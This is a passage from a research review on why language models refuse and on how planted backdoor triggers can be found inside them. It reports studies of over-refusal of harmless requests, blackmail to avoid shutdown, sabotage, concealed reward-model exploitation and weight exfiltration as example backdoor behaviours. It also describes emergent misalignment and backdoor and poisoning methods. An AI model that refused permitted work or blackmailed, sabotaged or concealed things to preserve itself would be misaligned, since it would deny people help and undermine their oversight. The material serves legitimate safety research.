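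The first table predicted refusals better. Its rank correlation with the effects of the 40 test words was 0.92, compared with 0.55 for the second table. The second table gave high scores to words such as "proteins" and "phytoplankton", which did not affect refusal. The researchers had chosen 16 of the test words because the tables disagreed about them, which exaggerates the gap somewhat. Both tables did well on the other 24.

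The ranking also differs between models. The other seven models' tables had rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with the first Qwen3.5-4B table, and other Qwen models matched it most closely. Still, 60 words were in the top 1% of all eight tables, whereas unrelated tables would be expected to share none. An auditor could reasonably reuse these 60 words for a similar model, but would have to measure the rest again.

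All eight models are open and have at most 27 billion parameters. The table covers only single English words, so it would miss a phrase whose words are harmless separately. It could also easily miss a trigger that somebody planted on purpose, because such a trigger need not have anything to do with harm.

People are not good at guessing which words belong on these lists. Before they had the table, Zhang and colleagues chose 24 words they expected to lower refusal, from six classes such as educational, professional and fictional contexts. None of the classes clearly lowered refusal, and words about containment raised it by 7.5 points.

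## Can a planted trigger be recovered from inside the model?

Nobody has a complete list of what makes an ordinary chat model refuse, so researchers can test an explanation of refusal but cannot check it against the right answer. If they plant a behaviour themselves, they know the right answer. They choose a trigger, finetune a model to do something unusual whenever the trigger is present, and see whether someone who doesn't know the trigger can find it by studying the model. Researchers call such a behaviour a backdoor, and a model built for this kind of study a model organism.

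### Meaningless strings and meaningful concepts

Many planted triggers are arbitrary, such as a prompt that ends in "abc123". The right explanation of such a backdoor is a list with one entry. The string is a trigger only because somebody chose it, so there is no natural feature to find. Trying strings until one works is also hopeless, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁴⁵ different strings of nine tokens.

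A semantic trigger is a concept, such as a topic or a belief about the situation. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (andrq, Hua and colleagues, 2025) justifies studying semantic triggers with examples of what a model might do, such as write insecure code when it detects that it is in real use, or copy its own weights elsewhere when it detects that oversight is low. An auditor could anticipate these actions without being able to guess the cues that lead to them. A semantic trigger also gives the auditor a natural feature to look for, because a model that responds to anything about fruit has to represent fruit somehow, and it probably did so before anyone planted the backdoor.

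A trigger can be hard to classify as either a fixed string or a semantic condition. Jan Betley, commenting on the post, gave the example of a command to install a software package version that does not exist yet. The command is a fixed string, but it also implies that the date is in the future. The post's first author replied that the trigger would count as semantic if the model also responded to the next version, or to future versions of other packages. Like the aconite question in the poison example, this tests whether the condition covers cases outside the list.

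### Working backwards from the response

The researchers assumed that an auditor knows the suspicious response and wants to find its trigger. They finetuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give one fixed reply whenever a prompt involved a particular concept. To make the training prompts, they had a language model rewrite ordinary requests to involve the concept without using the most obvious words for it. The finetuned models gave the fixed reply to 91–96% of new prompts with the trigger and to at most 1% of prompts without it.

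They tried two main ways of finding the trigger, both of which use only prompts that don't contain it. One adapts the gradient method described earlier, replacing the refusal measure R with the log-probability of the known reply y to a harmless prompt x. Each feature's score is then

gᵢ = dᵢ · ∇ log p(y | x),

averaged over prompts and tokens. The other method searches for a combination of features that produces the reply when added to the activations, with a penalty on their total strength that favours combinations of only a few. The researchers then read the descriptions of the top features.

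| Model | What the method should find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, saying it dislikes fruit | fruit | found |
| Says that snow and fruit don't mix | snow sports together with fruit | found |
| Warns against pseudoscience | astrology in prophetic language | found |
| Warns people about bananas | peanut allergy | not found |
| Names Phobos and Deimos as two moons | Mars | one related feature, at one of three layers |

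The snow-and-fruit model's trigger required both concepts at once. On neutral prompts, the gradient method ranked snow features highly but not fruit features. When the researchers switched to prompts that already mentioned snow, fruit features appeared. The search for combinations found both concepts in one step.

The astrology case was a blind test. One researcher planted the backdoor and another tried to find it, knowing only the fixed reply. The search returned eight candidate features. One represented astrological signs and another divine guidance, but others concerned email, genetic conditions and the word "usher". The second researcher identified the trigger by writing prompts that combined these themes in different ways and seeing which ones produced the reply.

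Both methods failed in the two more realistic settings. The banana model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should no longer eat bananas. When used to find what led to the model's warnings, the gradient method returned features for food safety and gluten, but also for thunderstorms and programming. The moons question used an ordinary Llama model with no extra finetuning, so a badly formed backdoor cannot explain that failure. In both settings, the search for combinations found vectors that produced the right response but had no readable connection to the trigger.

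The three successes also had an advantage that would be rare in practice, because the researchers had finetuned only the second half of each model. They did this so that a sparse autoencoder made for the original model would still fit the early layers. It also meant that any backdoor had to work from concepts the first half already represented, which are the kind the method looks for.

The replies may also have revealed the triggers. One gives a dislike of fruit as the reason for not answering, and the warning against pseudoscience strongly hints at astrology. (The steering experiments described earlier showed that a model's stated reason for refusing can be wrong, but here the researchers had written a true one into the reply.) The fruit features still ranked highest when the researchers used only the words "I won't answer", which is reassuring because those words don't mention fruit. But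 the model had learned them only as the opening of a sentence about fruit, and a commenter pointed out that this training could have created the connection. A comparison with people who guessed the trigger from the reply alone would show how much the features add.

A cleaner test would use a reply that is unrelated to the trigger, and the researchers tried something close to this. They trained a model to give odd advice about doing chores at high speed when a user mentioned working from home with slow wifi. The blind researcher found prompts that produced the advice, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance. The team discounted the experiment because the training had not gone as planned. It still shows a limit of using planted behaviours as a test, because an experimenter knows which trigger was in the training data but not whether the model learned a broader condition.

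### What finetuning leaves behind

An auditor with both the original and the finetuned model can compare them without knowing what response to look for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this with text unrelated to the planted behaviour. The researchers ran both models on 10,000 samples of web text, subtracted the original model's activations from the finetuned model's at a middle layer, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens.

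To interpret the average difference, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a token and looked at which words the model produced. They also added it to the finetuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. With its average difference inserted, the prompt produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference during a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the reply included a "cozy cat coffee".

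The researchers tested how useful these clues were by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also chat with both models. They used 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Compared with agents that could only chat, this agent did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim of the finetuning and over 30 times as well at identifying specific details, which implies that the chat-only agents almost never found those details.

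What this recovers is the subject of the training data, which may or may not be the trigger. To see why, write the difference between the two models on a text x as

h_finetuned(x) − h_original(x) = b + g(x),

where b is the same for every text and g(x) varies with the text. A backdoor has to depend on g, because it responds to some inputs and not others. If g is small whenever the trigger is absent, averaging over unrelated text leaves mostly b. In a model that mentions submarines whenever the conversation is about military matters, b might contain "submarine", "army" or both, with nothing to mark which is the trigger and which is the response.

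The constant part also seems to be a side effect of narrow training. When the researchers removed it, the finetuned models got worse on their own training data and better on unrelated data. They suspect it is a form of overfitting to a concept that all the training examples share. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data mostly removed the constant part, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

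That makes it doubtful whether success on model organisms would carry over to behaviours that arise in normal training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by planting the same three behaviours using seven training methods and two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The behaviours were the submarine habit just mentioned, a preference for Italian food, and a set of false beliefs about baking cakes. In the most realistic method, they altered part of the data that OLMo's developers had used to train it on preferences between replies, then repeated that stage of training.

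A behaviour that appears more often is easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each behaviour appeared at similar rates, in most cases within six percentage points of the realistic version. They then tried four techniques, including the activation differences just described and "activation oracles", which are models trained to answer questions about activations. Success still varied greatly with the training method, and the order of the methods changed from one behaviour, model and technique to another. The most consistent pattern was that the realistic method often produced behaviours that were harder to find, and behaviours that a clean model had acquired by training on another model's replies were usually much harder still. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

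Researchers can also look for a planted trigger in the weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argues that single neurons, usually considered hard to interpret, are easier to understand by what they add to the residual stream. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron is active for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

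Neurons are useful for an audit because each one has a fixed counterpart in the original model, and comparing the two requires no extra training or labelled examples. Finetuning can change what activates a neuron, which could in principle reveal a trigger, or what the neuron adds, which could reveal a response. Shone and Dunlap applied this comparison to models with backdoors and other planted behaviours, and report that it helped an auditor find what was hidden. They also find that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Their post describes unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, as often working like a backdoor. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

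Other researchers have trained models to describe a weight change in words. They finetune many copies of a model in known ways, then train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to answer questions about what changed. This training needs examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that for tools that describe activations, such examples cover a narrow range, so the tools must generalise to everything else. An adapter is likewise likely to be weakest on a trigger unlike any it was trained on, which is the kind an auditor would least expect.

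### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the need for known answers by training two networks together as a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only that description and produces ĥ, an estimate of h. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction.

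This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers start both networks as copies of the model under study and first train them on summaries of text, which keeps the descriptions in ordinary language. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, but their descriptions still contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. A claim that recurs at several tokens is more likely to be true, and general themes are more reliable than details. For example, a description might correctly say that a text is about Korean historical records but name a source the text never mentions. Such errors matter less for a semantic trigger than for an arbitrary one, where every character may count.

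The researchers tested NLAs on a model organism whose planted motive was more elaborate than a topic and a fixed reply. Marks and others had earlier trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. These included preferences for chocolate in recipes and against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it found that the model had learned about these habits as documented biases of reward models.

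Agents with an NLA succeeded without access to any training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Typically, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and found descriptions of the activations that mentioned known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve results in any version of the test. NLAs still raised the success rate when agents could search all the training data. They added nothing when agents could search only the pretraining data, where a simple search found the invented study almost at once. Auditors of a commercial model often won't have its training data to search.

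The behaviour in this test can be described as a list of 47 habits or as a single property, "reward models are known to favour this". The sparse autoencoders had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea. The NLA found the general idea, but did not significantly increase the number of habits that the agents discovered. This makes sense, because the preferences were invented. The property explains why the habits belong together, but an auditor who hasn't also read the list can't use it to predict new ones, or deduce that reward models supposedly like chocolate.

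It is less certain that the descriptions show what the model was representing at that moment. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model organism, so its own weights contained information about the Oxford study, and it might have mentioned the study whatever activation it received. However, NLAs for a later layer did not mention reward models, although they often mentioned particular habits. Those NLAs presumably began from the same model, so whether an NLA mentions reward models seems to depend at least partly on the activations.

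NLAs have also helped to find a trigger that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka, and still did so when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". "Vodka" would be an obvious entry for a trigger list, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the model reached that word. Across five conversations where the model switched language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply and seldom mentioned other foreign languages.

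The researchers inferred that the model had guessed, from slight and misleading cues, that the user's first language was not English. They suspected that the training data included faulty examples, with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, and then found such examples. A model trained on them could reduce its errors by guessing a prompt's original language. This guess explains the replies better than any one word does, even though it was wrong about the users.

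### Does a planted trigger use the model's ordinary components?

Gaperon, a family of open French and English models, has a language switch that its developers planted during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French, and another sequence makes them continue it in German. The triggers are arbitrary, but the models also write in French or German naturally when the preceding text is in that language. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used this to ask whether the planted and natural behaviours depend on the same components.

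They examined the models' attention heads. To find the heads that matter to the trigger, they ran the model on English text followed by a fake Latin trigger. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French continuation became. To find the heads that matter to ordinary French, they did the same with English and French versions of a text and no trigger. They took the ten heads with the largest effects in each case and compared the two sets with the Jaccard index,

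J = (number of heads in both sets) / (number of heads in either set).

If two sets of ten share m heads, J = m / (20 − m). Across models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the sets shared between three and six of their ten heads. Sets chosen at random would have an expected J below 0.01.

The partial overlap shows that the planted behaviour shares some of its mechanism with the natural one. The evidence that the shared heads are needed is mixed. Switching them off made German continuations much less likely, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the models' training data.

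*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model layer by layer. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens at the last position of the prompt, with no single head contributing more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position until the last layer, where the MLP turns it into a preference for French words. That MLP accounts for about 62% of the effect.

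In between, the signal is hard to recognise as French. The researchers trained probes to tell French text from English at each layer. The probes identified ordinary French correctly throughout, but in layers 17 to 26 they classified the triggered prompts as English. The signal was still there, because corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch, though it also damaged the model's other abilities. The planted and natural routes appear to join late, which fits the earlier result. Three heads that stood out for both the trigger and natural French in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30 of 32, after the layers where the probes fail.

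Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the model's natural representation of French. This is hard to establish because they found no stable French direction in those middle layers. A simpler explanation may be that the probes detect the language of the text so far, in which case "English" is the correct answer, since the triggered prompts are in English up to the trigger. The study compared these prompts with passages written in French. A better comparison would be English prompts that end with a plain instruction to reply in French, since the probes might miss the coming switch there too.

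Even this arbitrary trigger was slightly broader than its designers described. The original word order caused a switch 98.9% of the time, and four of the five other orders did so at least 96% of the time. The fifth, complete reversal, lowered the rate to 69.8%. Shuffling the tokens within and between words eliminated the effect. An accurate trigger list would therefore describe the trigger as these three words in almost any order.

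Both studies started with a known trigger, and their method depends on comparing prompts with and without it. An auditor who had only the model could find the components that produce French, but tracing back from those would lead to every ordinary reason for writing French as well as to the three-word Latin trigger.

Switching off an unknown backdoor is difficult for the same reason. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models by steering. They derived one steering direction from six general questions that Anthropic had earlier used to detect models with hidden backdoors. This direction worked no better than random ones. If backdoors shared a natural feature, such as a representation of being about to misbehave, the direction might have captured it. A direction computed from the trigger itself worked better, but using it requires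 knowing the trigger.

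## Why does training produce a general feature in one case and a set of cues in another?

Someone who plants a backdoor chooses the training examples, but the examples alone don't determine which rule the model learns. Developers who train a model to refuse have the same problem. If they finetuned a model on the 120 questions from the poison example, the list of six names and the feature "asks about poisoning" would fit the questions equally well, so something else must determine which one the model learns.

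Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that earlier training can determine how a model generalises from finetuning. Before finetuning, they trained models on documents discussing a specification, which is a statement of how the model should behave. Two models given identical finetuning could then end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed.

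### A simplified calculation

A small invented model shows what could favour one rule over another. Suppose that the push towards refusal is a weighted sum of features. One feature is harmfulness, which has strength a on every refused training example. Each refused example also has a cue of its own, such as a mention of a filing cabinet, with strength c. The answered examples have neither. All the weights start at zero, and each training step raises a weight in proportion to the strength of its feature on the refused examples. With n refused examples, harmfulness supplies this share of the push on each of them:

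n a² / (n a² + c²).

The strengths appear squared because a stronger feature gains weight faster and also contributes more per unit of weight.

If there is only one refused example and its cue is twice as strong as harmfulness (a = 1, c = 2), harmfulness supplies a fifth of the push. With 36 examples and 36 different cues, it supplies 90%. But if all 36 examples share one cue, such as the opening "Can you help me", that cue gains weight as fast as harmfulness does, and harmfulness's share drops back to a fifth. Adding answered examples that contain the cue would lower the cue's weight.

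On this account, a model is more likely to learn a general feature if the refused examples vary, if it already represents the feature strongly, and if the training data also includes harmless examples containing the cues. Real networks change their features as they learn, so the calculation is only a guide to what to look for in experiments.

### Cues left over from harmful requests

A harmful request usually contains harmless parts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* gives the example of someone who wants help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. Making a video is harmless, and so are the words "Can you help me". But a model trained to refuse this request can learn to associate the harmless parts with refusal, as well as the harmful ones.

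To isolate the harmless part, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training query and rewrite the query without the harm. They call the rewritten query a refusal trigger. They checked that GPT-4o would answer it, and repeated the process if it wouldn't. One training query asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. Its trigger asks how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office "legally and securely". GPT-4o added the last three words, which ought to make a refusal less likely.

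The researchers then had GPT-4o reword each trigger in three steps, each further from the training data. The first rewording kept the content and changed the words. In the second, GPT-4o could drop one element, which in this case was "legally". In the third, it could drop anything, and the result was only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

They tested these queries on an "uncensored" Llama 3 8B, a version that refuses very little, after finetuning it to refuse the original harmful queries. The training minimised

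L = α L_harmful + (1 − α) L_harmless,

where L_harmful measures how badly the model predicts refusals of harmful queries and L_harmless how badly it predicts helpful answers to harmless ones. The table gives the share of harmless queries that the model refused.

| Query | Before finetuning | Refusals only (α = 1) | With harmless examples (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted trigger | 3.63% | 100.00% | 71.37% |
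| Same content in new words | 3.23% | 100.00% | 70.56% |
| One element dropped | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Several elements dropped | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The results with α = 1 are weak evidence about cues, because a model trained only on refusals can fit its training data by refusing everything. In the last column, which is more informative, changing the words lowered refusal by less than one percentage point, whereas dropping content lowered it by up to 26. The cues therefore seem to be mostly content, such as offices and filing cabinets, rather than particular words. A Llama 2 model trained with a different method showed the same pattern, with refusals falling from 66.94% to 31.73%.

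### Repairing the cues with matched examples

If harmless content has become a cue for refusal, training the model to answer queries that contain it should weaken the cue. The researchers paired 248 of their extracted triggers with helpful answers and used them as the harmless part of the training data. They compared this with training on about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They also tried both sets with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and an automatic rule rewards acceptable ones.

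The table below shows results for the uncensored Llama 3 model. The first three columns of figures give its refusals of harmless prompts, and the last gives the share of harmful requests it did not refuse in SORRY-Bench, another public test.

| Training | School maths | General requests | OR-Bench hard prompts | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% | 17% | 86% |
| Supervised, Alpaca | 96% | 57% | 99.9% | 1% |
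| Supervised, matched | 1% | 21% | 59% | 8% |
| Reinforcement, Alpaca | 0% | 7% | 98% | 8% |
| Reinforcement, matched | 0% | 4% | 57% | 25% |

In supervised training, the 248 matched examples did far more to prevent over-refusal than the 22,000 general ones. The cost in safety was an increase from 1% to 8% in the harmful requests that the model failed to refuse. On two other sets of harmful requests, the increases were from 0% to 3% and from 0% to 2%. The cost was larger with reinforcement learning, where the rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 8% to 25%. (The measure counts stock refusal phrases, so a reply that neither refuses nor helps counts as a failure to refuse.)

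The repair was also incomplete, as the model still refused 59% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, compared with 17% before any of this training. It had learned to tell the harmful training queries from their harmless versions, but whatever it used to do so still led it to refuse many other harmless requests.

Leftover cues don't explain one figure in the table. After supervised training with Alpaca, the model refused 96% of school maths problems, which have almost nothing in common with requests about burglary or fake testimonials. It may instead have learned to refuse anything that didn't look like the Alpaca examples, which would be refusal by default, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies about unknown people. The matched examples would rule out this shortcut, because they resemble the harmful queries in nearly everything except the harm.

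How closely the harmless examples match the harmful ones matters a great deal. When the researchers trained on the versions with one element dropped, the model refused 55% of general requests instead of 21%, and failed to refuse 3% of harmful requests instead of 8%. The model learned a broader and more cautious rule when the harmless examples were a little less similar to the harmful ones.

### The form of the training reply

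The replies in the training data also affect which rule a model learns. *Refuse without Refusal* tested this by finetuning base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The requests were the same each time, but the replies to the harmful ones were either a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", a reason for not helping, or both.

Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on replies with a stock refusal followed by a reason. It answered 48% after training with the stock refusal alone and 71% with the reason alone. The model answered 80% of the safe prompts when the reasons named the act, such as counterfeiting money, compared with 66% when they referred only to "this kind of behavior". Results for Mistral-7B followed much the same pattern.

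The models were slightly less safe after training on reasons alone than after training on both parts of the reply. On two sets of harmful requests, the Llama model's compliance rate went from 2% on each to 2% and 6%, and Mistral's went from 1% and 0% to 4% and 6%.

The researchers conclude that stock refusals make a model rely more on superficial cues. This may be because the combined replies open with a short, often formulaic refusal whatever the harmful request, so a model can predict it from any cue that separates harmful requests from ordinary ones. But to predict that a reply will discuss the illegality of counterfeiting, the model has to represent what the request is about. Moving the stock refusal from the beginning of the reply to the end raised the share of safe prompts answered from 39% to 60%, perhaps because the model then had to produce the reason before it could refuse.

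A model can learn different rules from the same requests, depending on the replies it is trained on. A model trained on the combined replies refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while one trained on reasons alone gave instructions.

### A general feature from narrow training

Narrow training can also strengthen a single general feature. Betley and others found that finetuning a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) looks for the cause inside GPT-4o.

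The researchers created sets of conversations in which an assistant gives wrong information about one subject, and finetuned GPT-4o on each set. They asked the finetuned models open-ended questions and had another model judge what percentage of the answers were misaligned. One model, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct information did not become misaligned in this way.

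The model could have fitted the training data by learning only to give wrong advice about cars. To find out what it had learned instead, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model behind GPT-4o and looked for features that became more active after finetuning. One feature's activity increased notably more after training on wrong information than after training on correct information. In pretraining documents, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including a war criminal and a villain in a story. The researchers called it the "misaligned persona" feature.

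Steering experiments suggest that the feature helps cause misalignment. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and stronger steering produced more of them, although some answers were incoherent or ended abruptly. Subtracting the direction from the finetuned models' activations reduced misalignment. This almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but worked less well in the one trained on bad legal information, so the feature may be only part of the explanation for the second model.

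The method was more likely to find an old feature than a new one, because an autoencoder trained on the base model can show that finetuning strengthened an existing feature but could easily miss one that finetuning created. This limitation does not undermine the steering results, which concern what this particular feature does.

The uniformity of the training data may also have favoured the general feature. If every reply in the data is bad, a constant shift towards a worse character will fit the data, and the model doesn't have to learn when to give bad replies. As described earlier, narrow finetuning often leaves a constant change in a model's activations, and mixing in ordinary text mostly removes it. Adding good advice on other subjects might likewise have led GPT-4o to learn a narrower rule about cars.

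The refusals of maths problems show that a behaviour can spread far beyond the training data without a feature like this one. In both cases, the behaviour appeared on subjects that the training examples never mentioned. But the persona feature helps predict where the behaviour will appear, since one can ask what a villain would say about making money quickly.

### Near-copies, reasons and stories

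Developers usually want the opposite, for good behaviour to spread from a limited set of examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could do something seriously wrong. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the others, it has an incentive to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

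The researchers tried the obvious remedy. They generated near-copies of the dilemmas, collected about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude did not misbehave, and finetuned the model on them. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%.

They then changed the replies by generating the transcripts with extra instructions that encouraged Claude to consider its ethical obligations. They removed those instructions before training. The resulting replies made the same choices but more often explained them. Training on the best version lowered misbehaviour to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

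The most efficient training data was quite different from the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the model itself has no opportunity to misbehave. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests. They also gave better results on an automated audit covering a wider range of situations, whereas training on near-copies had not reduced misbehaviour on such audits.

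Claude drafted the advice and then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped the revision but kept the same user dilemmas, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. This is the strongest parallel with *Refuse without Refusal*, because in both studies better replies to the same requests made a large difference to what the model did elsewhere.

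The near-copies may have achieved so little partly because they left little error for training to correct. Claude had written the plain near-copy replies itself and already behaved well in most such dilemmas, so those replies were fairly likely under the model before training. GPT-4o would rarely have given wrong advice about cars, so learning to give it required a larger change. This explanation would also account for the success of the revised replies, which Claude would have been less likely to write unprompted, but the experiments did not test it.

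Kutasov and colleagues also found that good behaviour depended on a superficial cue. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. The researchers think that earlier safety training used almost entirely chat conversations and didn't cover situations where a model uses software tools, so the model fell back on patterns it had learned from pretraining text about AI characters, many of whom behave badly in science fiction.

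If that is right, changing those expectations should help even without examples of the right action. The researchers trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, none of which were written to resemble the tests. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning.

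Varying the training conversations also helped. The researchers took conversations containing harmful requests and, without changing the requests, varied the system prompts and added descriptions of tools the model had no reason to use. Training on a mixture that included these versions reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas faster than training on the simple conversations alone. Perhaps the model could no longer rely on the appearance of an ordinary chat as a cue for behaving well.

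All of this evidence comes from behaviour. It suggests that reasons and principles lead to a more general rule than demonstrations do, but it does not identify a feature in the model that represents the rule. The researchers say they do not fully understand why some of these methods work.

### Does alignment training usually generalise?

Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This agrees with the results for near-copies but is harder to reconcile with two other findings.

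In the study of the misaligned persona, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then finetuned it on secure code. With 120 examples, the measured misalignment fell to 0%, and small amounts of good data on unrelated subjects could also reverse the effect. Good behaviour generalised easily in this case, but the training only had to undo a recent change in a model that already had a well-established helpful character. Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character may have to produce behaviour that was never there.

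In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

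Selection probably explains part of the disagreement. The result concerns the strongest methods the agents found, while Lindsey's statement concerns what often happens. The agents also tried to improve scores on several tests at once, which makes a fix for the quirks of any single test less useful. Their result shows that training can generalise on well-defined problems, but "shape the model's character" is a much less definite aim than "score better on these tests of deception".

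### Supervised and reinforcement training

Supervised finetuning trains a model to reproduce a given reply word for word, while reinforcement learning usually rewards only some property of the model's own reply. One might therefore expect supervised finetuning to teach more incidental detail. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, tested this on mathematical reasoning. They trained copies of the same base model (Qwen3-4B or Qwen2.5-7B) on the same data, using supervised finetuning to teach some copies a teacher model's full solutions and reinforcement learning to reward others for a correct final answer.

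Supervised finetuning damaged other abilities more than reinforcement learning did. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 30.1% after supervised finetuning and 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

To compare the models' features, Shi and colleagues used crosscoders, the tool described earlier, and measured how far a feature belonged to the trained model with the ratio

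R = ‖d_trained‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_trained‖),

where each d is the feature's direction in one model and the bars denote its size. A value of 0.5 means that the two models share the feature equally, and 1 means that only the trained model has it. Most features were near 0.5 under both methods. But supervised finetuning produced many features above 0.8, which appeared early and then stayed largely the same, while reinforcement learning produced few.

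The exact number of new features is doubtful. Shi and colleagues trained their crosscoders with a penalty on the features' total strength, which Minder and colleagues had found can make shared features look new. But Shi and colleagues applied the same tool to both training methods, so the difference between the methods is more reliable than the counts.

They also looked for features behind the wider benefits of reinforcement learning. On five tests outside mathematics, they collected the questions that the reinforcement-trained model got right and the base model got wrong. They found 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger that were more active after training on all five tests. Switching these features off made the trained models fail on 14% to 46% of the collected questions. Amplifying them in the base models led those models to answer 13% to 56% of the questions correctly.

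The researchers' choice of questions limits what these figures can prove. They used only questions that the trained model had answered correctly and the base model had answered incorrectly, so the trained model's score could only fall and the base model's could only rise. Most questions had four or five options, so random guessing would get a fifth to a quarter of them right. The larger effects are therefore more persuasive than the smaller ones. Similar results on two tests that the researchers did not use to select the features give the claim some further support.

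None of these models learned to refuse, but the earlier experiment with Alpaca compared the two training methods on refusal. The uncensored Llama 3 model refused 96% of school maths problems after supervised training and none after reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning leaves more of the original model intact. But the reinforcement-trained model still refused 98% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. It responded normally to prompts that looked nothing like harmful requests, but was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that resembled them.

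Work on emergent misalignment also counts against any simple rule that one training method teaches cues and the other general features, because both methods can broadly change a model's character when the training rewards bad answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving wrong information or insecure code, and it too became broadly misaligned. The effect was stronger in a version that had not learned to refuse harmful requests. In its written reasoning, the trained model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

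### When unlearning works like a backdoor

Developers who want a model to lose dangerous knowledge face the same ambiguity. They typically train it to do badly on a body of dangerous text while keeping its performance elsewhere. The model could do this by losing the knowledge, or by keeping it and disrupting its own answers when it detects text on the dangerous subject. The second solution has the structure of a backdoor, with the subject as the trigger and the disruption as the planted behaviour.

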